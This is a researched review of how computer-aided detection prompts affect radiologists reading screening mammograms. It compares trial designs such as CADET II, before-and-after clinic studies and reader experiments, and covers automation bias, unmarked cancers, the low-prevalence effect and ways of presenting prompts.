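Nobody knows whether this happened in Plano. Bias can also make the prompts look less useful than they are. Nishikawa pointed out that radiologists in a study they plan to publish don't want colleagues to see the software catching cancers they missed, so they may search harder than usual and leave fewer cancers for the software to catch.

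One way to check is to have readers judge the same cases on separate occasions, once with the software and once without. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports that earlier comparisons of this kind gave results similar to those of sequential studies, but it found a larger gap when it tested a system for diagnosis. This is mildly reassuring about sequential studies. But readers who know they are in an experiment probably take more care than usual in both conditions, and the worry is about what they do on an ordinary working day.

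### One reader with CAD against two readers

CADET II, the large randomised trial that Lehman's group cited, compared one reader using CAD with double reading, which is standard in England. Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist then at the University of Aberdeen, led the trial. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the results.

The trial randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres, in a ratio of 1:1:28, to double reading only (1,152 women), a single reader with CAD only (1,182), or both (28,723). Almost all of the evidence comes from the third group, where the researchers compared the two methods on the same mammograms. The two small groups had 12 and 8 cancers, far too few to compare. Nishikawa also thought the design was clever because readers knew that they would have to rely on their own skill for some cases, which would come without CAD output,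 and so had less excuse for a cursory look.

The results for the 28,204 women in the third group whose data the researchers could use were as follows.

| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 | 198 |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

One reader with CAD found as many cancers as two readers, with about five more recalls per 1,000 women. That is impressive for software that appeared to have no effect in US clinics. Even with CAD, the English readers recalled fewer than half as many women as US readers typically did, so false prompts do not necessarily lead to high recall rates. However, these readers were unusually well prepared. Each had at least six years' experience, read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and received four days of training with the software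 for the trial.

Both methods found 170 cancers, only double reading found another 29, and only the single reader with CAD found another 28. The comparison included only these 227 cancers, so the sensitivities of 87.7% and 87.2% leave out any cancer that both methods missed. They are therefore too high, as Gilbert's group acknowledged, and can't be compared with the US figures.

CADET II was an equivalence trial, in which researchers decide in advance how large a difference they are willing to ignore and conclude that two methods are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small trial can easily miss a large difference. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, report that the 95% confidence interval for the difference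 in sensitivity ran from 7.4 percentage points lower with CAD than with double reading to 6.6 points higher.

The trial had no group in which one reader worked without CAD, so estimating whether CAD helped a single reader requires a figure from elsewhere. Studies suggest that two readers find 4 to 14% more cancers than one, according to ecancer's *Computer detection for mammograms* (2008). If two readers find 87.7% of cancers, one reader alone should find between 77% and 84%. The 87.2% found with CAD is above that range, which suggests that the software helped, but the lower end of its confidence interval is about 80%, which is inside the range. The trial's best estimate is that one reader with CAD finds about as many cancers as two readers, but its data are also consistent with CAD adding nothing.

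The borrowed figure may not apply to these readers either. People with that much experience might gain less than average from a second reader, so one of them working without any software could nearly match a pair. According to HealthDay, Gilbert's group said that its results applied to programmes that already use double reading, and that elsewhere CAD "has the potential" to raise detection to the same level.

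Azavedo and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence for a Swedish government agency, screened 1,049 abstracts and found four studies that met their criteria. They judged only CADET II good enough to rely on, and still rated the evidence insufficient to show that one reader with CAD was as accurate as two. In two of the weaker studies, a single reader with CAD found slightly fewer cancers than double reading, but neither difference was statistically significant. The single reader with CAD found 2.0 cancers per 1,000 in a US study of 6,381 examinations, compared with 2.4 for double reading, and 91.5% of the known cancers in a British study of 6,111 women, compared with 98.4%.

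Britain's screening programme had not replaced its second readers with CAD by 2011. That year, *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography* (Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues, 2011) used the trial's results to estimate the costs of doing so. In a large screening unit, dropping the second reader would save £1,176 per 1,000 women, but follow-up tests for the extra recalls would cost £764. Equipment, maintenance and training would cost more than the remaining savings, leaving the unit £227 worse off. If the gap in recall rates had been 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5, CAD would have saved money in all but the smallest units. Gilbert told AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) that clinics using CAD should have someone arbitrate recalls to keep the rate down. In the double-reading side of the trial, a third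 reader or a pair of readers already settled disagreements, so part of the gap may come from arbitration rather than the software.

### A practice that replaced its second reader

Gromet (2008), *Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection to Double Reading of Screening Mammograms*, came closer to measuring what CAD adds to one reader. Matthew Gromet headed breast imaging at Charlotte Radiology, a North Carolina practice that double-read its screening mammograms until 2003 and then switched to a single reader with CAD. He compared 112,413 mammograms from before the switch with 118,808 from after it. The same nine radiologists did the first readings before the switch and the single readings after it. The figures below are from Yee (2008), *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, except those in the last column, which are the number of cancers found divided by the sensitivity.

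| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 | All known cancers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reader of two | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 | 5.1 |
| Both readers | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 | 5.1 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 | 4.6 |

Gromet concluded that CAD made a single reader more sensitive with only a small increase in recalls. The case looks strong on sensitivity alone. CAD apparently raised the first reader's sensitivity by nine percentage points. A single reader with CAD was also slightly more sensitive than two readers, but that difference was not statistically significant.

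The cancer detection rate rose much less than sensitivity did. One reader with CAD found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.12 for the first reader without it. If CAD had raised sensitivity to 90.4% and cancer had been as common as before, the rate would have been about 4.6. Sensitivity rose mostly because fewer missed cancers came to light afterwards. Perhaps fewer of the women screened in the later years had cancer, or the records of missed cancers were less complete. Azavedo and colleagues noted that the length of follow-up was unclear.

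The 81.4% baseline may also understate how well someone reading entirely alone would have scored. The first reader before 2003 knew that a colleague would look at the same images and may have searched less carefully, as a reader expecting prompts might. When the practice in Gromet's study dropped its second reader, its recalls fell by 13 per 1,000. The study is good evidence that an experienced practice could make this change without obvious harm, but weaker evidence that the software was the reason.

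### Same product, different verdicts

Freer and Ulissey, Gromet, Gilbert's group, the facilities in Fenton's 2007 study and the British test-set trial all used versions of ImageChecker. The versions differed, but the choice of comparison probably explains more of the disagreement between the studies' results.

| Comparison | Example | Result with CAD | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test set, with and without prompts | British trial of 50 readers | No significant change | Unusual cases and alert readers |
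| Clinics before and after adoption | Fenton's 2007 study | 1% more cancers found per 1,000 women | Cannot show cancers found a year sooner |
| One reader with CAD against two readers | CADET II | 198 cancers against 199 | No single reader without CAD |
| Same reader before and after prompts | Freer and Ulissey | 20% more cancers | Cannot show a less careful first look |

Test sets can understate the benefit of prompts. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* points out that readers who know they are being tested tend to catch more cancers on their own, which leaves fewer for the software to add. The mix of cases also affects the result. Alberdi and colleagues found that prompts helped with some cancers and hurt with others in the British trial, and that the two effects happened to cancel out. A different mix could have produced a gain or a loss.

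Before-and-after studies can also understate the gain in sensitivity from CAD, because cancers that aren't found until the next screening don't count as misses. Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, shows how much this could distort the results. If a centre finds 800 cancers a year and another 200 are found after an all-clear, its measured sensitivity is 80%. If CAD then finds 100 more that would otherwise have waited until the next screening, measured sensitivity rises to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. If 100 such cancers had counted as misses before CAD, the earlier figure would have been 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%, and the gain would have been nine points instead of two.

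The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that Fenton's figures could hide a benefit. Levman concludes that CAD was helping, which doesn't follow. Levman suggests a safer measure, the number of cancers found in the first round of screening with CAD. Fenton's 2007 study comes close to that, since the seven facilities had used the software for 18 months on average. Their detection rate rose by about 1%, compared with 12.5% in the example, but there were so few cancers in the CAD period that chance could have hidden a 12.5% gain.

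Nishikawa sorted 11 of the largest studies by design. Those that compared periods before and after adoption found less than 2% more cancers on average, while sequential studies, which compared the same reader before and after prompts, found 5.3% more. He wanted to discard the first group, although he had himself explained why the second might be biased. A meta-analysis of both kinds, summarised by Guerriero and colleagues, found that CAD significantly increased a single reader's recalls but not the number of cancers found. The sequential studies make it likely that prompts help readers find some cancers they missed at first look, though the gain is probably smaller than Plano's 20%. They don't show how many cancers readers miss at first look because they expect the prompts.

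A trial could settle this by randomly assigning women to a single reader with or without CAD. Gromet told Yee that such a trial would be ethically difficult, because some women would have only one reader and no software. US clinics still read nearly all their screening mammograms that way in 2001.

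## Cancers the software did not mark

If readers rely too much on CAD, they should do worst on the cancers it fails to mark. An average over all cancers can hide this, so researchers have to sort the cancers by whether the software marked them, then compare readers' decisions with and without prompts.

In the British trial of ImageChecker, 50 readers judged every case with and without prompts, at least a week apart. Taylor, Champness and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported no overall effect in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening* (2005). The confidence interval for sensitivity was 76% to 80% both with and without prompts. They also tested a second set of 120 films, chosen to favour the software. Each of its 44 cancers had previously been missed by a reader, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that ImageChecker had marked.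 With prompts, the average sensitivity of 35 readers rose from 78% to 81%, just short of statistical significance.

A City University London group studying the reliability of people and computers working together obtained the data from the first set. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) counted how often a reader was right about a case in one condition and wrong about it in the other.

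| | Right only with prompts | Right only without prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers marked correctly | 147 | 113 |
| Cancers not marked correctly | 73 | 89 |
| Cancer-free cases with no prompts | 103 | 42 |
| Cancer-free cases with prompts | 443 | 495 |

In 2,988 pairs of decisions about cancers, the decision made with prompts was better 220 times and worse 202 times. Many of these pairs would have differed anyway, because experts often judge the same film differently on different days. But readers tended to do better with prompts where the software was right and worse where it was wrong, whereas chance differences should go both ways equally often, whatever the software had marked. If the software's correctness made no difference, a pattern this lopsided would turn up about 3% of the time.

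The clearest effect was in cancer-free cases that the software left unmarked, where the false recall rate fell from 15.5% without CAD to 9.7% with it. A blank printout apparently reassured readers, which was justified in these cases, but it might reassure them just as much when there was a cancer. Taylor's trial couldn't test this properly because the software had missed only about 15 of the 60 cancers and left only a handful of those films completely blank.

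### Twenty misses in thirty cancers

The City group therefore built a new set of 60 cases containing 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. It had placed prompts only in the wrong areas on 11 of those 20, and no prompts on the other nine. The cases came from ImageChecker's developers, who had used them to train the software. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes how the group made the set resemble the earlier ones. It was the same size as each batch in Taylor's trial, with only slightly more cancers and slightly fewer that the software had marked correctly. The group wanted readers to use the prompts as they had before, and feared that readers who noticed how often the software failed would compensate.

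Twenty readers from Taylor's trial judged the set once, with prompts. The study initially had no comparison group because it was planned only to estimate how often readers make mistakes when the software does. Average sensitivity was 52%, against 76% with prompts in Taylor's trial. The prompts might have misled the readers, or the cancers might have been very hard to see. To find out which, the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same films without prompts.

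Six of the most experienced of these 19 then looked at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was. From their answers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Judges could not see some of these six cancers even with a magnifying glass. The lower half of the table leaves out those six cancers.

| | Marked correctly | Marked only in the wrong place | No marks |
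| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **All 30 cancers** | 10 cancers | 11 cancers | 9 cancers |
| Recalled by readers with prompts | 81% | 53% | 21% |
| Recalled by readers without prompts | 90% | 66% | 46% |
| Gap | 9 points | 13 points | 25 points |
| **Without the six probably invisible ones** | 10 cancers | 9 cancers | 5 cancers |
| Recalled by readers with prompts | 81% | 55% | 33% |
| Recalled by readers without prompts | 90% | 67% | 54% |
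| Gap | 9 points | 12 points | 21 points |

The gaps for both kinds of unprompted cancer were statistically significant with or without the six invisible cancers. For the other 24 cancers, overall sensitivity was 61% with prompts and 73% without them.

Many of the readers seem not to have noticed that the software had become much worse. Only 10 of the 20 returned the questionnaire afterwards. Four of those 10 thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, although that proportion had roughly doubled. Five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

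### Missing prompts or stricter readers?

The group could not assign readers to the two conditions at random, because it added the second condition only after seeing the first results. The two sets of readers had similar experience, but 12 of the 20 with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. That difference probably mattered little, since Taylor's trial had found no significant difference in sensitivity between professions.

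The 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers is a bigger problem. A prompt in the right place should make a reader more likely to recall the woman, yet the readers with prompts recalled fewer of these cancers. They also recalled fewer healthy women, 10% against 14%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they suggest that the readers with prompts were less willing to recall anyone. They may have been like that to begin with, or using CAD may have made them so.

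The obvious correction is to subtract the 9 points from the gap on unmarked cancers. That leaves 16 points, or 12 excluding the invisible cancers, as the effect of the missing prompts.

Even this may be too generous. Readers who become stricter change few decisions on cancers that nearly everyone spots, but many on cancers that only about half of readers spot. Odds account for this better than percentage points do. On correctly marked cancers, the odds of a recall were 9 to 1 without prompts and 4.3 to 1 with them, a factor of 2.1. On the five visible cancers with no marks, the odds were 1.17 to 1 without prompts and 0.49 to 1 with them, a factor of 2.4. Readers who were equally strict about every film would produce almost the same pattern.

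Five cancers is also a very small sample. Readers with prompts made about 100 decisions about them and got about 33 right, and 16 of those 33 were on a single cancer. The significance test compares readers, so it provides little evidence about whether another five cancers would show the same gap. The 2004 study, often the first that people turn to on this subject, is on its own weak evidence that the missing prompts in particular were to blame.

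### The same readers, with and without prompts

Better evidence comes from studies in which each reader judged the same cancers with and without the software. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) re-examined the paper forms on which Taylor's 50 readers had drawn the areas that worried them. The forms covered 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. An expert radiologist identified 82 signs of cancer on the films of these cases, and the software had correctly marked 48 of them.

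When readers had CAD, they were 4.7 percentage points less likely to draw a sign that the software had not marked correctly, and 3.7 points less likely to rate it as suspicious. They were 1.6 points more likely to draw a correctly marked sign, and 2.0 points more likely to rate it as suspicious. All four changes were statistically significant, but the decreases and increases cancelled out in the average. These results support the 2004 finding but suggest a much smaller effect. The software's failures were also closer to what its users expected than in the 2004 study.

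The forms also showed that in 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, the reader had overlooked the cancer and recalled the woman for something harmless. Trials count such a recall as a success, and it may be one if follow-up tests find the cancer anyway. The number of these recalls was the same with and without CAD, so they don't explain the group's other results.

Stephen Taplin, then at the Group Health Cooperative in Seattle, led a similar study in the United States. According to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart, once with CAD and once without. A third of the women had stayed free of cancer for two years, a third had developed it within a year, and a third in the second year.

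| Cancers diagnosed within a year | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Visible and marked | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Visible but unmarked | 37.4% | 30.1% |

The contrast between marked and unmarked cancers was statistically significant and appeared again among the cancers diagnosed in the second year. A general increase in strictness can't easily explain the contrast, since the same readers detected no fewer of the marked cancers. Taplin concluded that radiologists may have been deferring to the software and that "it is hard to ignore the technology".

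The table also shows that the unmarked cancers were harder to find. Without CAD, readers found 37% of them, compared with 83% of the marked ones. The gap with CAD was 53 points, but 45 points of it were there without the software, so it cannot all be attributed to missing prompts.

Both studies used the marks the software happened to make. Zheng and colleagues (2001) instead varied the prompts, according to a summary by Alberdi and colleagues. Seven radiologists read digitised mammograms in five conditions, one without prompts and four with different rates of missed cancers and false prompts. When the prompts were less accurate, the radiologists missed more of the cancers in unprompted areas. This design comes closest to isolating the cause, because only the prompts change while the images stay the same. But the study had only seven readers and took place in a laboratory.

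Lehman and colleagues, however, report that researchers in a large study using digital mammograms from the Digital Mammography Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST) concluded that CAD had no impact, beneficial or detrimental, on radiologists' interpretations. Health Imaging's *Missing the mark?* quotes Elodia Cole of the Medical University of South Carolina and colleagues, who found that few readers became more sensitive with CAD even though they had room to improve.

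This is evidence against over-reliance on CAD, particularly against the idea that readers follow the software blindly. It doesn't rule out the smaller effect that Taplin found, because Taplin's readers showed no change on average either. The order of events may also matter. Health Imaging describes radiologists who rarely changed their decisions after adding CAD. If they had decided before the prompts appeared, a missing prompt was unlikely to influence them.

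The most worrying result from ordinary practice is that a subgroup of 107 radiologists in Lehman's study had a sensitivity about six points lower with CAD than without it. The experiments suggest that missing prompts could explain part of that drop, but probably not all of it. If the software failed to mark 20% of cancers, a loss of 7 points on those cancers, as in Taplin's study, would lower overall sensitivity by about 1.5 points. Even the 21-point gap from the 2004 study would lower it by only about four.

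### Able readers and difficult cancers

CAD might also help some readers and hinder others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for such differences in the data from Taylor's trial. They defined the difficulty of a cancer, *d*, as the share of the 50 readers who missed it without prompts. They measured each reader's discriminating ability, *s*, from the same unprompted readings:

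*s* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Someone who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The readers in the trial scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

The group then fitted two logistic regressions, one to the decisions made with prompts and one to those made without. Each gives the probability that a reader of ability *s* recalls a woman whose cancer has difficulty *d*. The estimated effect of CAD is the difference between the two:

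effect(*d*, *s*) = *p*<sub>with</sub>(*d*, *s*) − *p*<sub>without</sub>(*d*, *s*)

The researchers had no theory about the shape of these curves, so they used a stepwise procedure that tries squares, cubes and products of the two variables, and keeps a term only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty for extra complexity. When they plotted the result, CAD seemed to help readers with an ability below 0.65 and hinder those above it. To check this against the raw decisions, they split the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5.

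For the 44 less discriminating readers, sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose by 0.016 with CAD (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028), a gain of about 32 out of 1,977 decisions. For the six most discriminating readers, sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers fell by 0.145 with CAD (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.257), a loss of about 13 out of 89 decisions.

The researchers called their method exploratory, and the result is best read that way. They drew the dividing lines after seeing where the effect was, which tends to exaggerate the effect and makes the confidence intervals less reliable than they look. The estimate of the loss also comes from only six people.

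Luck is another possible explanation. The researchers singled out the six readers because they had scored best without prompts, and some of that success was probably luck that would not repeat. Without prompts they found 40% of the harder cancers, while the other readers found 29%. A fall of 14.5 points takes them to about 26%, close to the other readers' 29%, which is roughly what one would expect if luck had raised their earlier score. The researchers thought this unlikely because ability and sensitivity were not significantly correlated across readers, but the p-value was 0.08, so this is weak evidence against luck.

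In their 2008 analysis, Alberdi and colleagues had avoided most of this problem by measuring ability over both conditions. The top 10 to 20% of readers still seemed to do worse with CAD on some moderately difficult signs, but the software had marked those signs correctly, so a missing prompt can't have been the cause. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that prompts mainly distract very good readers, or that these readers see so many false prompts that they come to treat a prompt on a doubtful spot as a reason to dismiss the spot. Taylor's group had found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. The idea that CAD harms the best readers is worth testing, but it doesn't yet justify redesigning a screening programme.

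### Looking less or thinking again

A missing prompt could lead a reader to miss a cancer in at least two ways. The reader might search an unmarked film less thoroughly and never see the cancer. Or, as Fenton suspected, the reader might see the cancer but take the absence of a prompt as a sign that it is harmless.

Psychologists who studied automation bias in simulated flight tasks blamed reduced vigilance, which fits the explanation that readers search for less time. For mammography, the direct observations favour the explanation that readers change their minds. Researchers working with the City group watched readers for about a month, in the trial and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud. Some readers treated the absence of a prompt as evidence against a recall. Prompts could also make a reader more likely to recall. One reader, looking at dense breast tissue, said that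 "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", and decided she would probably recall the woman, although the area didn't look like a mass.

The software was meant to help both readers find abnormalities, but they used it to judge ones they had already found. According to Alberdi and colleagues, ImageChecker's label included a warning that a user should not be "dissuaded from working up a finding" because the device had failed to mark it.

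The City group found no evidence that readers had cut their searches short, but it had no record of where they looked or for how long, which eye-tracking experiments can supply. The forms from Taylor's trial give an indirect clue. If readers were mainly changing their minds about areas they had seen, they might still have drawn those areas and given them a lower rating. But the drop in unprompted signs drawn at all (4.7 points) was at least as large as the drop in those rated suspicious (3.7 points). This would fit a shorter search, but it would also fit a reader who noticed an area, decided it was harmless and didn't draw it. Both probably happen, and we can't tell from these data how often.

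The remedy depends on why readers miss these cancers. If they stop searching too early, a clinic could withhold the prompts until the reader has marked every area of concern. This would help less if a reader searches properly but then talks herself out of a recall. Taplin's group recommended addressing that problem with training in the abnormalities that CAD tends to miss, namely masses, asymmetries and distortions in the structure of the breast, according to Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006).

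### How much reassurance is a blank film worth?

A reader who takes comfort from an unmarked film may be reasoning correctly rather than being complacent. About 5 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, as in Lehman's study. Suppose the software marks 90% of cancers and leaves 27% of cancer-free films unmarked (both figures are from the 2004 paper). For simplicity, the table counts every cancer the software misses as an unmarked film.

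| Per 1,000 women | Cancer | No cancer | Chance of cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film marked | 4.5 | 726 | 6.2 in 1,000 |
| Film unmarked | 0.5 | 269 | 1.9 in 1,000 |
| All films | 5 | 995 | 5 in 1,000 |

Readers are supposed to attend to the prompts and ignore their absence, but the absence of prompts is more informative. A prompt somewhere on the film barely changes the odds of cancer, because most healthy women's films have one too. If the film has no prompts, the chance of cancer falls by more than half.

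Alberdi and colleagues report the software's specificity on their test set as 27%, but their table lists 18 of the 30 cancer-free cases as unmarked, which is 60%. In Taylor's trial, the software left 21 of 120 cancer-free cases unmarked, or 17.5%. The chance of cancer on an unmarked film would be 2.9 in 1,000 if the specificity were 17.5%, and 0.8 in 1,000 if it were 60%. With any of these figures, an unmarked film is evidence against cancer, so the argument still holds.

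The City group accepted this and concluded that telling readers to disregard a missing prompt may be "normatively incorrect", meaning bad advice about how to weigh evidence. The advice may also be impossible to follow, since readers may not notice that the missing prompt has influenced them. The group suggested teaching readers a rule that gives a missing prompt about the right weight.

That weight is well short of complete trust. If the Plano radiologists had recalled only women whose cancers the software had marked, they would have found 40 cancers, one fewer than the 41 they found without prompts, because they would have gained the eight that prompts added but lost the nine that the software missed.

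How much a missing mark should reassure a reader also depends on the cancer. The 90% figure is an average over all cancers, most of which are fairly easy to see. Readers need reassurance about the faint and ambiguous areas, and the software is worst at those too. In Taylor's trial, when readers working without prompts found a cancer, the software had marked it 86% of the time, compared with only 42% when they missed one.

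Suppose a reader notices a faint area and puts the chance of cancer at 4%, and the software leaves 80% of similar harmless areas unmarked. Both numbers are invented. The table shows how much the lack of a mark should lower the reader's estimate, depending on how often the software marks cancers of this kind.

| Share of such cancers that the software marks | Chance of cancer if the area is unmarked |
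| --- | --- |
| 90% (the figure for all cancers) | 0.5% |
| 77% (missed cancers in Burhenne's study) | 1.2% |
| 42% (readers' misses in Taylor's trial) | 2.9% |

A reader who believes the 90% figure will conclude that a missing prompt cuts the risk to an eighth of what it was, and will send the woman home. If the true figure is 42%, the risk has fallen by only about a quarter, and the missing prompt is a poor reason to drop a recall. The 42% comes from a set with an unusual number of difficult cancers, so the figure for ordinary screening may be between the two. But readers who trust the 90% figure will tend to underestimate the risk, because relying on a missing prompt, though sensible for films in general, is much less sensible for the films where they are most tempted to do it.

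Experience won't necessarily correct this. Alberdi and colleagues point out that readers who use CAD for longer will learn that it makes mistakes, but also that it is usually right. They will most easily notice its failures on cancers they can see unaided, where they need its help least. The group suggested tuning the software to the cancers that people tend to miss, even if its average sensitivity stayed the same. It also suggested adding invented cases with wrong prompts to readers' normal work, rarely but often enough to remind them what the software's errors look like. The group expected this to be controversial, though pilots already train in simulators where the machinery fails far more often than in the air.

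## Searching for rare targets with prompts on the screen

At least a third of the cases in Taylor's trial and the City group's 2004 study were cancers, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary screening. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, so readers may not search a test set the way they search at work.

The best-known demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare is a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which Kunar (2022) summarises in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

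Some of these misses are slips by people who have got used to pressing the "absent" key, but the effect persists when participants can correct a wrong key press. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed two other causes. When targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and want more evidence before calling something a target. Eye-tracking supports the first, since people make fewer eye movements when targets are rare and more often fail to look at the target.

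Expert radiologists seem to do the same. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the daily work of 14 breast radiologists at a large academic hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one radiologist, and the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work were found by all six. The images carried CAD overlays, so the prompts did not prevent the effect.

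The two conditions differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argued that radiologists should, if anything, try harder when the cases look like real patients. That is reasonable, but people may also try harder when they know they will be scored. A fair comparison is probably impossible, because radiologists would notice immediately if half of a morning's patients had cancer.

False alarms also fell in the clinic, from 27% to 20%, although chance could explain that difference. A stricter threshold for recall would produce both changes, but perhaps not this many misses. If the radiologists had been equally good at telling cancer from healthy tissue in both conditions, a threshold strict enough to reduce false alarms by that much should have raised misses from 12% to about 17%. (This assumes the standard model, in which radiologists' suspicion follows one bell curve for films with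 cancer and another for healthy films.) Misses beyond that could come from stopping the search too early. But only 50 healthy cases went through the clinic, so the true false-alarm rate there could have been as low as 11%, in which case a stricter threshold alone would produce 28% misses.

This is another reason an enriched test set may understate the benefit of CAD prompts. It may also understate the harm, because readers who are inclined to stop searching early may also be quicker to treat the absence of marks on a film as a reason to stop.

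### Looking for a T among Ls

Trafton Drew, a psychologist at the University of Utah, had already studied prompts with common targets. In a 2012 experiment, observers found 81% of targets without prompts, according to Health Imaging. With prompts, they found 97% of the targets the software marked but only 56% of those it left unmarked. At those rates, prompts help overall only if the software marks more than about 61% of the targets. The observers also looked at less of the image when they had prompts, which is direct evidence of the shorter search that the City group could not measure. Drew's group saw a clear increase in missed unmarked targets only when the software was mainly used to find targets rather than to help judge them.

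Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, then made the targets rare. Thirty Utah students searched artificial images for a perfect T among Ls and imperfect Ts. They searched four blocks of images, some with prompts and some without, in which either 50% or 10% of images contained a target. Students were much more likely to miss a target if the software had missed it, and this effect was larger when only 10% of images contained one, according to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*. The researchers suggested that people who expect the software to mark most targets start to demand more evidence before deciding that something unmarked is a target.

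If so, hiding the prompts might help. In a second experiment, 31 new students could see whether the software had marked a spot only after they clicked on it. This time, when the software missed a target, the students were no more likely to miss it than when they worked without the software. The software also produced a small but significant improvement when targets were rare, but not when they were common.

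This is encouraging, but Kunar points out that Drew and colleagues compared each display only with having no prompts, not with the other display. The students also earned points for good searches, which may have led them to query the software more often than they otherwise would. A searcher who doesn't notice a target won't click on it, so this kind of display cannot serve CAD's original purpose of correcting oversights.

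### Cancers pasted onto healthy mammograms

Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, has run similar experiments with real mammograms. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) trained people with no medical background to look for rare cancers. Correct prompts helped them, but when the software marked the wrong place or nothing, they missed more cancers than people who never had prompts. The researchers concluded that searchers relied on the prompts at the expense of their own judgement.

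In Kunar's 2022 experiments, each student saw 1,000 mammograms per condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. Kunar made these by pasting copies of four real tumours onto healthy mammograms. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60 of the 100 cancer images and marked the wrong place in another 20, and the last 20 had no box. Of the 900 healthy images, 225 had a false prompt.

In the City group's and Taplin's studies, the unmarked cancers were harder to see than the marked ones. This method avoids that problem because the experimenter chose which cancers to mark, so the unmarked ones were no harder to see on average.

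The drawback is that the task is very different from a radiologist's work. The students were about 19 years old and had practised on a dozen examples. In one experiment they took an average of 1.3 seconds to judge each image. Radiologists in a Dutch reader study took 70 seconds per case, though each case included several images.

The students also had far better reason to follow a prompt than screening readers did. About one in five prompts marked a cancer, compared with roughly one in 400 for early CAD in ordinary screening. Kunar's "low prevalence" of 10% is also about 20 times the rate in screening. Testing a much lower prevalence would require each participant to view thousands of images, which is one reason these studies use students.

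### Warning people about the software

One remedy is to tell people that the software makes mistakes. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested this in three experiments, each with 40 people who had no training in mammography. Half read a message praising the prompts, and the other half read a warning.

The first warning, which was mild, said that using the prompts incorrectly was likely to make people miss a cancer. It had no detectable effect on misses or false alarms.

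The second, much blunter warning said that the prompts were often wrong and told people, partly in capital letters, to ignore them. When half the images contained a cancer, the warned group missed fewer of the cancers whose box was in the wrong place (a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, p = 0.04). The group also raised fewer false alarms over false prompts and missed no more of the correctly marked cancers, but it did no better on cancers with no box.

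In the third experiment, Kunar and Watson gave the same blunt warning but put cancers in only 10% of the images. The warned group again raised fewer false alarms in response to false prompts (a difference of about one standard deviation), but it no longer missed fewer cancers. Cancer is much rarer than that in a clinic, so there is little reason to expect a warning to help radiologists find more cancers.

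None of the three experiments had a group that read a neutral message, so some of the difference may come from praise making people worse rather than from warnings making them better. Either way, people told to ignore the prompts still followed them to some extent. A red box is hard to ignore, and ignoring it in these experiments would have been a mistake, since it was right for 60% of the cancers.

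People in the first experiment also judged whether each mass they found was cancerous or benign. They were more likely to call a cancer benign if the software had marked another place in the image. This fits Fenton's suspicion that readers see a cancer and then dismiss it, although Kunar's laboratory has not found the effect in every experiment.

### When to show the prompts

Kunar also ran two experiments, with 20 students in each, to test whether the approved order, with prompts only after an unaided search, is better than showing them from the start. In the first, students could ask to see the prompts after answering. In the second, they always saw the prompts after answering, and then answered again. The table compares the results of each arrangement with the same students' results when the prompts were there from the start. "No clear difference" means the difference was not statistically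 significant.

| | Prompts afterwards, if the student asked | Prompts afterwards, always |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cancers missed | 32%, against 26% from the start | 21%, against 29% from the start |
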